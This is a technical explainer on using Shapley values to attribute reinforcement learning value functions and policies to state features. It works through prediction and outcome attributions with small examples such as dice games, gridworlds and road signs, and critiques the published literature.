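# Shapley-value attributions of reinforcement learning value functions to state features

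## Value functions, Shapley values and the question of where reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things and collecting numerical rewards. Most agents also learn to estimate a value function, which maps each situation to a single number, the expected future reward. The Shapley value comes from the mathematics of cooperation. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way for a group to split what its members earn together. Researchers who want to explain reinforcement learning agents treat the variables that describe a situation as the members of the group and the predicted reward as the earnings, then compute a share for each variable.

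These shares are easy to compute in small cases but also easy to misread, mostly because it is hard to work out what each one is a share of.

### States, returns and critics

At each step $t$ the agent observes the state of its environment, $S_t$, chooses an action, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ (one number, possibly zero or negative) and arrives in a new state. A state is a list of features, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$. In a maze these might be the two coordinates of the agent's position and a yes/no entry for whether it holds a key. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is everything the agent collects from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

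$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 4 at $k = 4$ adds $4 \times 0.95^4 \approx 3.26$ to the return. Chance can enter through the policy and through the environment, so the value function averages over it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

An agent almost never knows $V^\pi$ and has to learn an estimate of it, $\hat V$, from experience. This estimate is the critic, and it can be wrong. The usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning, which *TRACE* (2026), a paper on assigning credit within long tasks, traces to Richard Sutton's work of 1988. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent adjusts its old estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the temporal-difference error, the part in brackets:

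$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,]$$

The target for the new estimate contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, so a reward reaches distant states through the estimates of the states in between. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a reward of 10 for leaving the third, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and all estimates at zero. On the first walk through, only cell 3 changes, to 10. On the second walk, cell 2 becomes $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and on the third, cell 1 becomes $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) describes the same spread, one site at a time, for a walker searching a line for rewards. The agent calculates the 8.1 using only a reward of zero and the estimate of 9 for cell 2. It stores one number per cell, with no record of which reward produced it.

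### Reward provenance

The missing information is reward provenance, meaning which rewarded events a state's estimated value derives from. In the corridor, provenance is obvious because there is only one reward. With two or more rewards, the value alone is generally not enough to recover it.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down a value of 3.52. Because each value is a sum of expected rewards, a reader can't tell from the value alone whether it comes from one large reward or several small ones.

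Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, turn this into an impossibility argument. Their agent starts at a fork and does not discount rewards. Each branch leads to a second choice, between an ending worth 2 and an ending worth 1. The best ending on either branch is worth 2, so the starting state and both first moves have a value of 2. Nobody can tell from that value alone which ending the agent is heading for. Yau et al. conclude that anyone who wants this information has to collect it while the agent trains. Their proof uses action values, and they note that the same reasoning holds for state values.

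The result only rules out recovering the source from the value estimates. Someone who still has the environment can run the agent and watch where it picks up reward. But as Yau and colleagues also point out, such a simulation can disagree with what the agent learned, for instance when the test environment differs from the training one. In the corridor, if the reward of 10 is removed after training, cell 1 keeps its value of 8.1 for two more full walks and drops to zero on the third. During those two walks, a simulation would show no reward anywhere, even though the 8.1 still comes from the old reward at the end of the corridor.

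A stimulus that is not itself rewarding can also acquire value, which psychologists study in animals as conditioned reinforcement. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, a neutral stimulus first acquires a stored value through a form of temporal-difference learning, and that value then enters the animal's reward function when it makes later decisions. A cue that got its value from food, for example, can then act as a reward itself.

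Suppose a trained agent's critic gives a surprisingly high value to a state in which the agent stands in a corridor holding a key. One question is how much of that value is due to the position, the key, or the two together. Another is which event was rewarded. Even if most of the value is attributed to the key, the designer may have rewarded opening a door, reaching a chest behind the door, or handing the key to somebody. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) separates the two questions. It splits an agent's value into bars, one per type of reward (damage to enemies, damage to allies), and treats the parts of the input that mattered most to a given bar as something a person might also want to know. Shapley values divide a number among inputs. Any claim that the result also reveals something about the source of the reward needs separate support, even though the result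 is called an "attribution".

### How Shapley values divide a number

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $F$ and a characteristic function $v$, which gives a number $v(C)$ to every coalition $C$, meaning every subset of the players. (The small $v$ here has nothing to do with the value function $V$.) The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

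The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution to coalition $C$. The factorials look arbitrary until one pictures the players entering a room one at a time. Each fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $C$ enter before $i$. The formula is therefore the same as an average over orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{|F|!}\sum_{O} \bigl[v(B_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i(O))\bigr]$$

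where $O$ runs over all orders and $B_i(O)$ is the set of players who enter before $i$ in that order.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Let $v(C)$ be 1 if a coalition can pass a vote and 0 if it can't. No party can pass a vote alone but any two can, so the party that enters second always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The table lists the deciding party for each of the six orders in which the parties can enter. In the last column, the threshold is two thirds of the seats instead.

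| Order of entry | Deciding party, simple majority | Deciding party, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | B | A |

Under a simple majority, each party casts the deciding vote in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each party with 49. The coalition formula gives the same result. Party C's marginal contributions are 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to A alone, 1 to B alone and 0 to A and B together, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its weighted sum is 1/3. Under the two-thirds rule, a coalition needs both A and B to win, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0.

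Shapley's case for this rule rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: for two games $u$ and $v$ with the same players, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\phi_i(u) + \beta\phi_i(v)$.
- Symmetry: if two players make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same share.
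- Nullity: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues remark in passing that it does. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) give equal division as a counterexample in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*. Equal division gives every player the same amount, which satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but breaks nullity. In the two-thirds parliament, it would give a third of the credit to party C, which never changes a result. They also show that if nullity is replaced with a weaker condition, the rules that satisfy the new set are every mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. When Shapley values are used to explain an agent, nullity prevents a feature that contributes nothing from receiving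 credit.

Game theorists usually set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero because a group with no members earns nothing. With state features, the empty coalition stands for knowing nothing about the state, and the prediction in that case is rarely zero. Efficiency then makes the Shapley values sum to the difference between the state's value and this baseline. In the trained corridor, with the reward still in place, the three cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. If the baseline is their average, about 9.03, the Shapley values for cell 1 sum to $8.1 - 9.03 = -0.93$, although every reward in the corridor is positive.

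### Choosing a characteristic function

The two parliaments have the same parties and seats, and both divisions satisfy all four axioms, but the characteristic function $v$ differs. Shapley's theorem gives a unique division for each $v$ but no way to choose $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raise this objection to explaining models with Shapley values in general. They list published methods that all cite the uniqueness theorem but define $v$ differently and get very different results for the same model. They consider the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to trust any particular method. They seem right that the theorem can't justify choosing one method over another, but one can still argue that a particular $v$ suits a particular purpose.

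In a parliament, the voting rules define $v$ for every coalition, but a value function takes a full state as input and so does not define $v$ for a subset of features. A critic trained on two coordinates and a key can evaluate "x = 3, y = 1, key = yes" but not "key = yes, position unknown". The Shapley formula needs a number for every such partial description, so the analyst has to decide whether to fill in the missing features from all states, fill them in only from states that match the known features, or make the agent act without them. Policies have the same problem. *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining policies, has to define a characteristic function for partly observed states before it can compute anything.

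How much hangs on the decision is clear from another example in Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign shows two features, an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. Consider two versions of the car:

- Agent A follows the arrow and ignores the distance. If it can't see the arrow, it picks a side at random.
- Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10 miles, and picks at random only if it sees neither.

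Both agents turn right every time when the whole sign is in view and half the time when it is hidden, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 0.5 between the arrow and the distance. For agent A, the arrow gets all of it. For agent B, the arrow and the distance get 0.25 each, because whichever becomes known first raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. An observer who saw the cars only with the full sign in view could not tell the agents apart and would have to assume one of these attributions.

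The road-sign example divides the probability of an action, but a reinforcement learning agent offers other numbers to divide. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out three:

- Behaviour attribution divides the probability that the policy picks a given action.
- Outcome attribution divides the return the agent would obtain if its policy saw only some of the features.
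- Prediction attribution divides the return that a critic, or an outside observer, predicts from partial knowledge of the state.

People routinely apply Shapley methods to critics, which yields a prediction attribution, whatever they hoped to learn. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes its feature attributions from a value critic, and earlier projects ran SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on value functions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) objected that those earlier projects had never worked out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts.

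## Attributing the value a critic predicts

In the same 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues also proposed a characteristic function for value functions, and their 2025 framework builds on it. Imagine an observer who can see only part of the state and wants to forecast the agent's return. The observer has the critic and knows how often the agent visits each state. Given the values $s_C$ of the features in coalition $C$, the observer takes every state with those values and averages the critic's estimates, weighting each state by the agent's visits:

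$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

Here $S$ is a state drawn at random from the agent's visits, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the share of visits to $s'$ among all visits to states that match $s_C$. Beechey and colleagues call this the prediction game. An observer who knows every feature forecasts $\hat V(s)$, because only $s$ matches. An observer who knows nothing forecasts the critic's average over all visits. A prediction attribution divides the difference between these two forecasts among the features. The SHAP package fills in the unknown features without using the known ones, which gives different numbers if features are correlated.

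Only the observer lacks information. The agent still sees the whole state and acts as usual, so a feature can get a share without affecting what the agent does. If each turn in the road-sign example gives the self-driving car a reward of -1 and reaching the destination gives 10, the first junction (right arrow, 10 miles to go) has a value of 8 and the second (left arrow, 2 miles to go) has a value of 9. The car visits both equally often, so an observer who knows neither feature predicts 8.5. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart, so each gets -0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. The distance gets this share even for agent A, which ignores it.

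### Why the observer should average

The observer could forecast in other ways, such as taking the critic's lowest estimate among the matching states. Beechey and colleagues justify the average with their Proposition 43, which shows that, of all forecasts that use only the known features, the average has the smallest mean squared distance from the critic's full estimate.

The proof is short. Write $m(S_C)$ for the average $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C]$ and let $g(S_C)$ be any other forecasting rule. Then

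$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat V - g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\hat V - m)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat V - m)(m - g)] + \mathbb{E}[(m - g)^2]$$

Among states that share the known features, $m - g$ is constant and $\hat V - m$ averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The first term doesn't involve $g$. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $g = m$. For example, if two equally common states share the known features and have values of 8 and 9, a forecast of 8.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 8 has 0.5.

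This holds for squared error; for absolute error, the median would be best. It also concerns distance from the critic's estimates, which is the same as accuracy about the return only if the critic is right. In the three-cell corridor, removing the reward makes the critic wrong, and cell 1's total attribution rises over the next two walks. It was -0.93 with the reward in place. After one walk without the reward, the critic's estimates are 8.1, 9 and 0, which average 5.7, so cell 1 gets +2.4. After a second walk, only the 8.1 is left, and cell 1 gets +5.4.

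### A dice game

Beechey and colleagues work through a game in which each episode begins with a roll of two dice. The agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each action, the episode ends with probability 0.5, and the agent then earns 1 if the dice total 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The agent plays optimally and the value estimates are exact.

In state (3,6), the agent re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. A 4, 5 or 6 on the new die makes a winning pair, so it has an even chance of getting one. A winning pair is worth 1, because the agent can simply keep it until the episode ends. The value $x$ of (3,6) therefore satisfies

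$$x = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12 x\right)$$

which gives $x = 2/3$, or 0.67. Similar equations give 0.50 for a 5 next to a 4 or lower, and 0.36 for two dice that both show 4 or lower.

Suppose the observer knows only that the first die shows 3. The second die could show 1 to 4 (value 0.36, with each pair making up 1.8% of the agent's visits), 5 (0.50, with 2.7%) or 6 (0.67, with 2.4%). The average weighted by visits is 0.45. If the observer knows only that the second die shows 6, the average is 0.90, because half of the first die's possible values already make a winning pair and the agent stays longest in those states. If the observer knows neither die, the forecast is 0.66. This is higher than the plain average over the 36 pairs, about 0.55, because the agent keeps good dice and so spends more time in good states.

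The observer can learn about the two dice in either order:

| Order | Change from the 3 | Change from the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First die, then second | 0.45 - 0.66 = -0.21 | 0.67 - 0.45 = +0.22 |
| Second die, then first | 0.67 - 0.90 = -0.23 | 0.90 - 0.66 = +0.24 |
| Average | -0.22 | +0.23 |

The shares add up to 0.01, which is how far the predicted value of (3,6) lies above the average for visited states. The total is small because the state contains one very good die and one bad one, whose shares nearly cancel.

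In state (1,1), each die gets -0.15. This is smaller in magnitude than the -0.22 for the 3, even though (1,1) is a much worse state and, next to a 6, a 3 is no worse than a 1. The attributions in (1,1) are smaller because once the observer has seen one low die, a second lowers the forecast by only another 0.09. The attribution of a feature value therefore depends on the state it appears in.

Beechey and colleagues found that, across all 36 states, a die's attribution is negative exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls that die. They describe the policy as re-rolling every 4, which can't be quite right. A 4 next to a 6 already wins, and a policy that re-rolled it would lower the value of (3,6) from 0.67 to about 0.63. The pattern still holds after this correction, since a 4's attribution is about +0.01 next to a 6, where the agent keeps it, and -0.17 next to a 5, where the agent re-rolls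 it.

They suggest that prediction attributions might therefore help an agent decide what to change, and leave this to future work. However, a negative attribution doesn't always mean that the agent should change a feature. Take a game with one die, in which the reward is the number showing at the end and each action ends the episode with probability 0.6. Re-rolling is worth 3.875, so the agent should keep a 4. But the average visited state is worth about 4.58, because the agent spends most of its time holding a 4, 5 or 6. The 4 therefore gets an attribution of -0.58, even though re-rolling it would be a mistake. The negative attribution means that the state is worth less than the average visited state, not that the agent could get something better by changing it.

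### Why the attributions average to zero

Averaging a feature's prediction attributions over the states the agent visits always gives zero (Corollary 46 in Beechey and colleagues), so this average can't provide the single importance score per feature that people often want for the whole agent.

To see why, fix a coalition $C$ and average the observer's forecast over all visits:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_S(C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(S)]$$

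The observer sorts the visits into groups that share the known features and takes the average of each group. The average of those group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average however the observer sorts the visits. So $v_S(C \cup \{i\})$ and $v_S(C)$ have the same mean for every $C$, and feature $i$'s marginal contribution to every coalition averages to zero. Its Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of those contributions, so it averages to zero too. At the two road junctions, the attributions of -0.25 and +0.25 cancel.

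In their main text, Beechey and colleagues explain the result by the efficiency axiom. Efficiency alone implies only that the sum over all features averages to zero, so one feature could still average +1 and another -1. Their proof rules this out using the argument about group averages.

Ranking features by their signed average attributions over visited states therefore amounts to ranking sampling noise, at least if the analyst used the prediction game as defined. Averages over some other set of states can still be informative. In the dice game, for example, the first die's average attribution is negative over the states where it shows a 3, because the agent re-rolls every 3.

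The usual way round the cancellation is to average absolute values. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of agents that run industrial air compressors, is typical.<br>

The compressor study measured how much each input contributed to the policy's output by taking the mean absolute SHAP value over 120 test states, with 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background. Air pressure had the largest mean, followed by the nearest demand forecast. The same method works on a critic.

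The mean absolute value of a feature's prediction attributions measures how much the feature typically moves the forecast in either direction. This average can hide differences that a reader might expect an importance score to show. Suppose one feature has an attribution of +1 in half of all visits and -1 in the other half, while another has -10 in one visit out of 20 and about +0.53 in the rest. Both have a mean absolute value of 1, so the average doesn't distinguish the second feature, which marks a rare disaster, from the first.

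Features that never vary are a worse problem. If a trained agent always holds the key, telling the observer so rules out no states and doesn't change the forecast. The key gets zero attribution in every state and ranks last, even if the agent could not earn any reward without it.

### SHAP on value functions

Researchers were attributing value functions before anyone had defined this game. In a 2020 conference paper, Ke Zhang, Peidong Xu and Jun Zhang applied SHAP to an agent for emergency control of power systems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues followed it with a journal article, *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (2022, first published online in 2021). According to Beechey and colleagues, both papers attributed the state-value function.

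They put *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) in the same group. The paper combines SHAP with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Schreiber and colleagues concluded that their approach could explain the agent's policy and how features affect each action. They also reported a 21.49% improvement in travel time over fixed-time signals, but this is evidence about the controller, not the explanations.

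The weak step is inferring policy from action values. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues test this step on a small grid where each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 10, and moving north is best everywhere. The value of moving north is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the predicted value from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets an attribution of -0.5. Yet the agent would go north and get a return of 8 whether or not it could see its row. They concluded that such explanations have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". By 2025 they had softened this position, and they now consider prediction worth explaining in its own right, provided that readers don't mistake this for an explanation of behaviour.

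Most recent applied work uses Shapley values to explain policies rather than the values a critic predicts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SHAP in this field as treating the policy as the model, with a state as input and an action as output. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which trained and tested an agent on data from 3,070 patients, used SHAP to compare the agent's policy with that of clinicians. It presents the results as an explanation of the learned policy, not as evidence about the treatment's effects.

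Beechey and Şimşek still include prediction among the attributions they approximate for larger problems, and *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* feeds attributions from a value critic back into training.

### Comparing two actions

An agent that picks the action with the highest value responds only to differences between the actions' values. An empty road might add 2 to the value of every traffic-light setting. It would then get a large share of each action's value even though it didn't influence the choice.

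Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by dividing the difference itself. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, let $a^*$ be the best action and let $a$ be an alternative. Their characteristic function is

$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a), \qquad v(\emptyset) = 0$$

where $Q^C$ comes from training a separate agent that receives only the features in $C$. The resulting counterfactual Shapley values add up to $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$, the predicted return that the agent would give up by taking $a$ once. By linearity, each one equals the feature's share of $Q(s,a^*)$ minus its share of $Q(s,a)$. Shi and colleagues published a later version as *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The similarly named *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*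 (2026) is about something else, since it divides a return among time steps and not among state features.

Shi and colleagues also have a version that divides the difference in state values, $V(s^*) - V(s')$, where $s^*$ and $s'$ are the states that the two actions lead to. They apply it to a grid where moving right is always best. From position (0,0), moving right leads to a state worth 11, with shares of 3.2 for the first coordinate and 7.8 for the second. Moving up hits the wall and leaves the agent where it was, in a state worth 9, with shares of 3.2 and 5.8. The differences are 0 and 2.0, so all the credit goes to the coordinate that moving right changes, which is more sensible than the ordinary shares. Moving down also leads to a state worth 9, but against that alternative the shares become -1.1 and 3.1. The total difference is still 2, but the state below has a different first coordinate.

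The two versions can have different totals, because an action value includes the reward for the step itself and the value of the next state does not. This matters in Shi and colleagues' taxi example, where dropping off a passenger gives a reward of 20 and completes the task. When the passenger is aboard and the taxi is at the destination, dropping off is the best action. Yet the published shares for dropping off, compared with one of the driving moves, are -3.9, -1.9, -0.3 and 0.2, which sum to -5.9. Shares of $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$ can't have a negative sum when $a^*$ is the better action. The state-value version could produce a negative sum, but Shi and colleagues recommend action values for environments like this, so it is unclear what quantity the four numbers are shares of.

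Setting $v(\emptyset)$ to zero also affects the attributions. Suppose moving right beats moving up by 2 in every state. An observer who knew nothing about the state would forecast a gap of 2, so in the prediction game no feature would get credit. With a baseline of zero, the features' credits must sum to 2. An agent retrained on fewer features may also learn to behave differently, so a counterfactual Shapley value can mix a feature's contribution to the forecast with its contribution to the learned behaviour.

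### Reading a prediction attribution

The sign of a prediction attribution is easy to misread, as Beechey and colleagues' version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses and loses a point for every wrong one. Suppose it guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. The code must be AB or BA, so the agent will lose another half point on average. If no letter had been right, the code could only have been BB and the agent would have lost no more points. The clue gets a large negative prediction attribution because the other clue would have meant a smaller expected loss. It is still useful to the agent, which would otherwise have three codes to choose from.

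If the key in the corridor gets +2, learning about the key raises the critic's forecast by 2 on average over the orders in which an observer could learn the features. The observer starts from the average forecast over visited states. The attribution doesn't show whether the agent would earn less if it couldn't see the key, because that depends on what the agent would do instead, and the prediction game never changes the agent's behavior.

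## Attributing the return an agent obtains

If the agent in the corridor couldn't see whether it holds the key, it might act differently, perhaps by going back to look for one, and so collect a different return. Prediction attributions don't account for this change. Beechey and colleagues (2023) objected that an analyst who never lets the policy change can't learn what a feature is worth to the agent. They proposed hiding the feature from the agent and measuring the return it then gets. The Shapley values of that return are called an outcome attribution.

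### Building the outcome game

A policy takes a full state as input, so the analyst first has to decide what the agent does in state $s$ if it sees only the features in coalition $C$. Beechey and colleagues use the same kind of average as in the prediction game, but they average action probabilities instead of values:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

This is the same as drawing a state at random from the agent's visits to states that match the known features, and letting the agent act as it would there. For example, if the agent goes east on three quarters of its visits to the bottom row, an agent that observes only that it is in the bottom row goes east with probability 3/4.

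The averaged policy imitates the original and may be a poor way to act. Of all policies that use only the known features, it has the smallest mean squared distance from the original action probabilities. The proof is the same as for the observer's forecast, with $\pi(a \mid S)$ in place of $\hat V(S)$. Retraining is another way to define a policy under missing features, but a retrained agent may not share the original's mistakes. Averaging works for any policy. Occasionally it puts probability on an action that isn't available in $s$, such as marking an occupied square in a board game. The analyst then sets that probability to zero and rescales the rest.

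Next, the agent acts on the averaged policy whenever it is in $s$, and on its ordinary policy everywhere else:

$$\mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The agent acts on partial knowledge whenever it is in $s$, so if it fails to leave $s$, it must do so again at the next step. Since it behaves normally in all other states, any change in return comes from its actions in $s$. When every feature is known, the return is $V^\pi(s)$. When none is known, the agent acts in $s$ the way it acts on average across all its state visits. The outcome attributions divide the difference between these two returns among the features.

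The returns come from the environment, so an outdated critic doesn't distort them. In the three-cell corridor, the agent only walks forward, so hiding features doesn't change its actions, and every outcome attribution is zero with or without the reward at the end. By contrast, the prediction attribution for cell 1 rose to +5.4 after the reward disappeared. Computing outcome attributions takes a lot of work because, as Beechey and Şimşek point out, the analyst needs a separate return estimate for every pair of state and feature subset.

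Suppose a door gives a reward of 10 if the agent arrives with a key and 0 otherwise. The agent has a key in half of its visits and walks to the door either way. In a state with a key, learning about it raises an observer's forecast from 5 to 10, so the key's prediction attribution is +5. Its outcome attribution is 0, because the game hides only information about the key, and an agent that can't see its key still walks to the door and collects 10. Taking the key itself away would reduce the return to 0. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note in *BXRL*, a paper about explaining recurring patterns in what agents do, that a feature can be deeply embedded in how the environment works and still get zero if the agent doesn't need it for its decisions.

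### A five-state gridworld

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the outcome game on a small grid. State 1 is at the bottom left, and state 2 is to its right. State 3, state 4 and the goal lie above state 2, in that order. The agent never visits the fifth state, which is in the left column. Each action has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is but still receives the -1. Episodes start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the optimal policy goes east from state 1 and north from everywhere else.

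Over two episodes, one from each starting point, the agent visits state 1 once and states 2, 3 and 4 twice each. State 1 therefore makes up 1/7 of all visits and the others 2/7 each.

In state 1, a wall blocks the way north, so the agent can only make progress by going east. If it goes east with probability $q$, it needs $1/q$ attempts on average to reach state 2, which is worth 7, so its expected return is $7 - 1/q$. In state 2 the agent has to go north, and if it does so with probability $q$, its expected return is $8 - 1/q$.

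| Agent knows | Chance of east in state 1 | Return from state 1 | Chance of north in state 2 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

An agent that knows only x can act as well as one that knows the full state, because state 1 is the only state the agent visits in the left column and every state in the right column requires the same action. An agent that knows only that y = 1 could be in state 1 or state 2, and state 2 is twice as common.

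With two features there are only two orders to average over. In state 1:

$$\phi_x = \tfrac12[(6-0)+(6-4)] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac12[(4-0)+(6-6)] = 2$$

And in state 2:

$$\phi_x = \tfrac12[(7-6.83)+(7-6.5)] = \tfrac13, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac12[(6.5-6.83)+(7-7)] = -\tfrac16$$

The y-coordinate gets a negative share in state 2 even though it is accurate. An agent that knows nothing about its state goes north six times out of seven, since north is the right move on most of its visits. The only state where east is right is in the bottom row, so an agent that learns it is in the bottom row becomes more likely to go east. This helps in state 1 and hurts in state 2. Beechey and colleagues take this as a reminder that a little knowledge can do harm.

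The negative sign remains if the agent, instead of imitating, picks the odds of going east that give it the best average return over the states it might be in. Knowing nothing, it would go east 29% of the time and get 6.59 from state 2. Knowing y = 1, it would go east 41% of the time and get only 6.29. The sizes of the attributions do depend on imitation, though. Without any information, this agent would get 3.55 from state 1, where the imitating agent gets 0, and x's share there would drop from 4 to about 1.9.

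The y-coordinate helps the agent on balance, despite its share of -1/6 in this state. In states 3 and 4, each coordinate gets +1/12, and the average outcome attribution over the four states, weighted by visits, is 5/7 for x and 2/7 for y. Prediction attributions would have averaged to zero here because their baseline is an average over all states. The baseline for outcome attributions is the return from acting without seeing either coordinate in the state being explained, so their average can be nonzero. Beechey and colleagues point out this difference but leave open whether the average of outcome attributions is a useful summary. It seems to give a sensible answer in this grid.

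### Hiding features in every state

The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the agent acts on the averaged policy in every state, not just the one under study. It computes Shapley values for each state and then averages them over the agent's visits. For example, a self-driving car may need to see pedestrians in only a few situations but road markings in nearly all of them, and someone deciding which parts of the road system to improve would want to know how much each matters over whole journeys.

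In the gridworld, an agent that sees neither coordinate needs an average of 7 attempts to leave state 1 and 7/6 attempts to leave each of the next three states, for a total of 10.5 actions and a return of -0.5. An agent that sees only y needs 3 attempts in state 1, 1.5 in state 2 and one each in states 3 and 4, for a return of 3.5. In state 1, x therefore receives an attribution of 4.5 and y receives 2. In state 2, x receives 0.5 and y receives 0, because seeing only y adds as many actions in state 2 as it saves in states 3 and 4.

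Averaged over visits, these global attributions are 0.86 for x and 0.36 for y. The 2023 paper reports 1.43 and 0.64. Swapping the visit shares of states 1 and 2 produces those numbers, so the published figures are probably a mistake. Both pairs of figures rank x above y.

The local version can understate how much an agent relies on a feature that it needs all the time, since the agent sees every feature again as soon as it leaves the state. Hiding both coordinates in state 2 lowers the agent's return by 1/6 locally and 1/2 globally. But the global version hides features in every state, so the agent may reach states that the original agent rarely or never visited, where the averaged policy has little basis for choosing actions. The 2025 framework defines only the local version, and "outcome attribution" below refers to that one.

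### Prediction and outcome side by side

The two attributions differ most clearly in Gridworld-A, the 2023 paper's grid where going north is best everywhere. In state 1, the row has a prediction attribution of -0.5, but both coordinates have an outcome attribution of zero because the averaged policy still goes north every time.

In the self-driving car example, the answer can also change from one state to the next. At the first junction (right arrow, 10 miles), both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so the arrow and the distance both have an outcome attribution of zero, but each has a prediction attribution of -0.25 and can raise the probability of turning right. At the second junction (left arrow, 2 miles), a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode with a return of -1. A car that picks at random has an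 expected return of $\tfrac12 \times 9 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 4$, while one that reads the sign gets 9, and the attributions must add up to the difference of 5.

The split between the arrow and the distance depends on the agent. Agent A follows the arrow and ignores the distance, so the arrow gets 5 and the distance 0. Agent B can use either, so each gets 2.5. The averaged policy, however, gives 2.5 each for both agents. On the roads the agents have driven, "2 miles" always appears with a left arrow, so averaging over visits with "2 miles" gives a left turn every time, even for an agent that never reads the distance. Beechey and colleagues accept this and treat the two features as equally informative. An outcome attribution can therefore credit a feature that the policy ignores, which is awkward if the aim is to find out what the agent uses.

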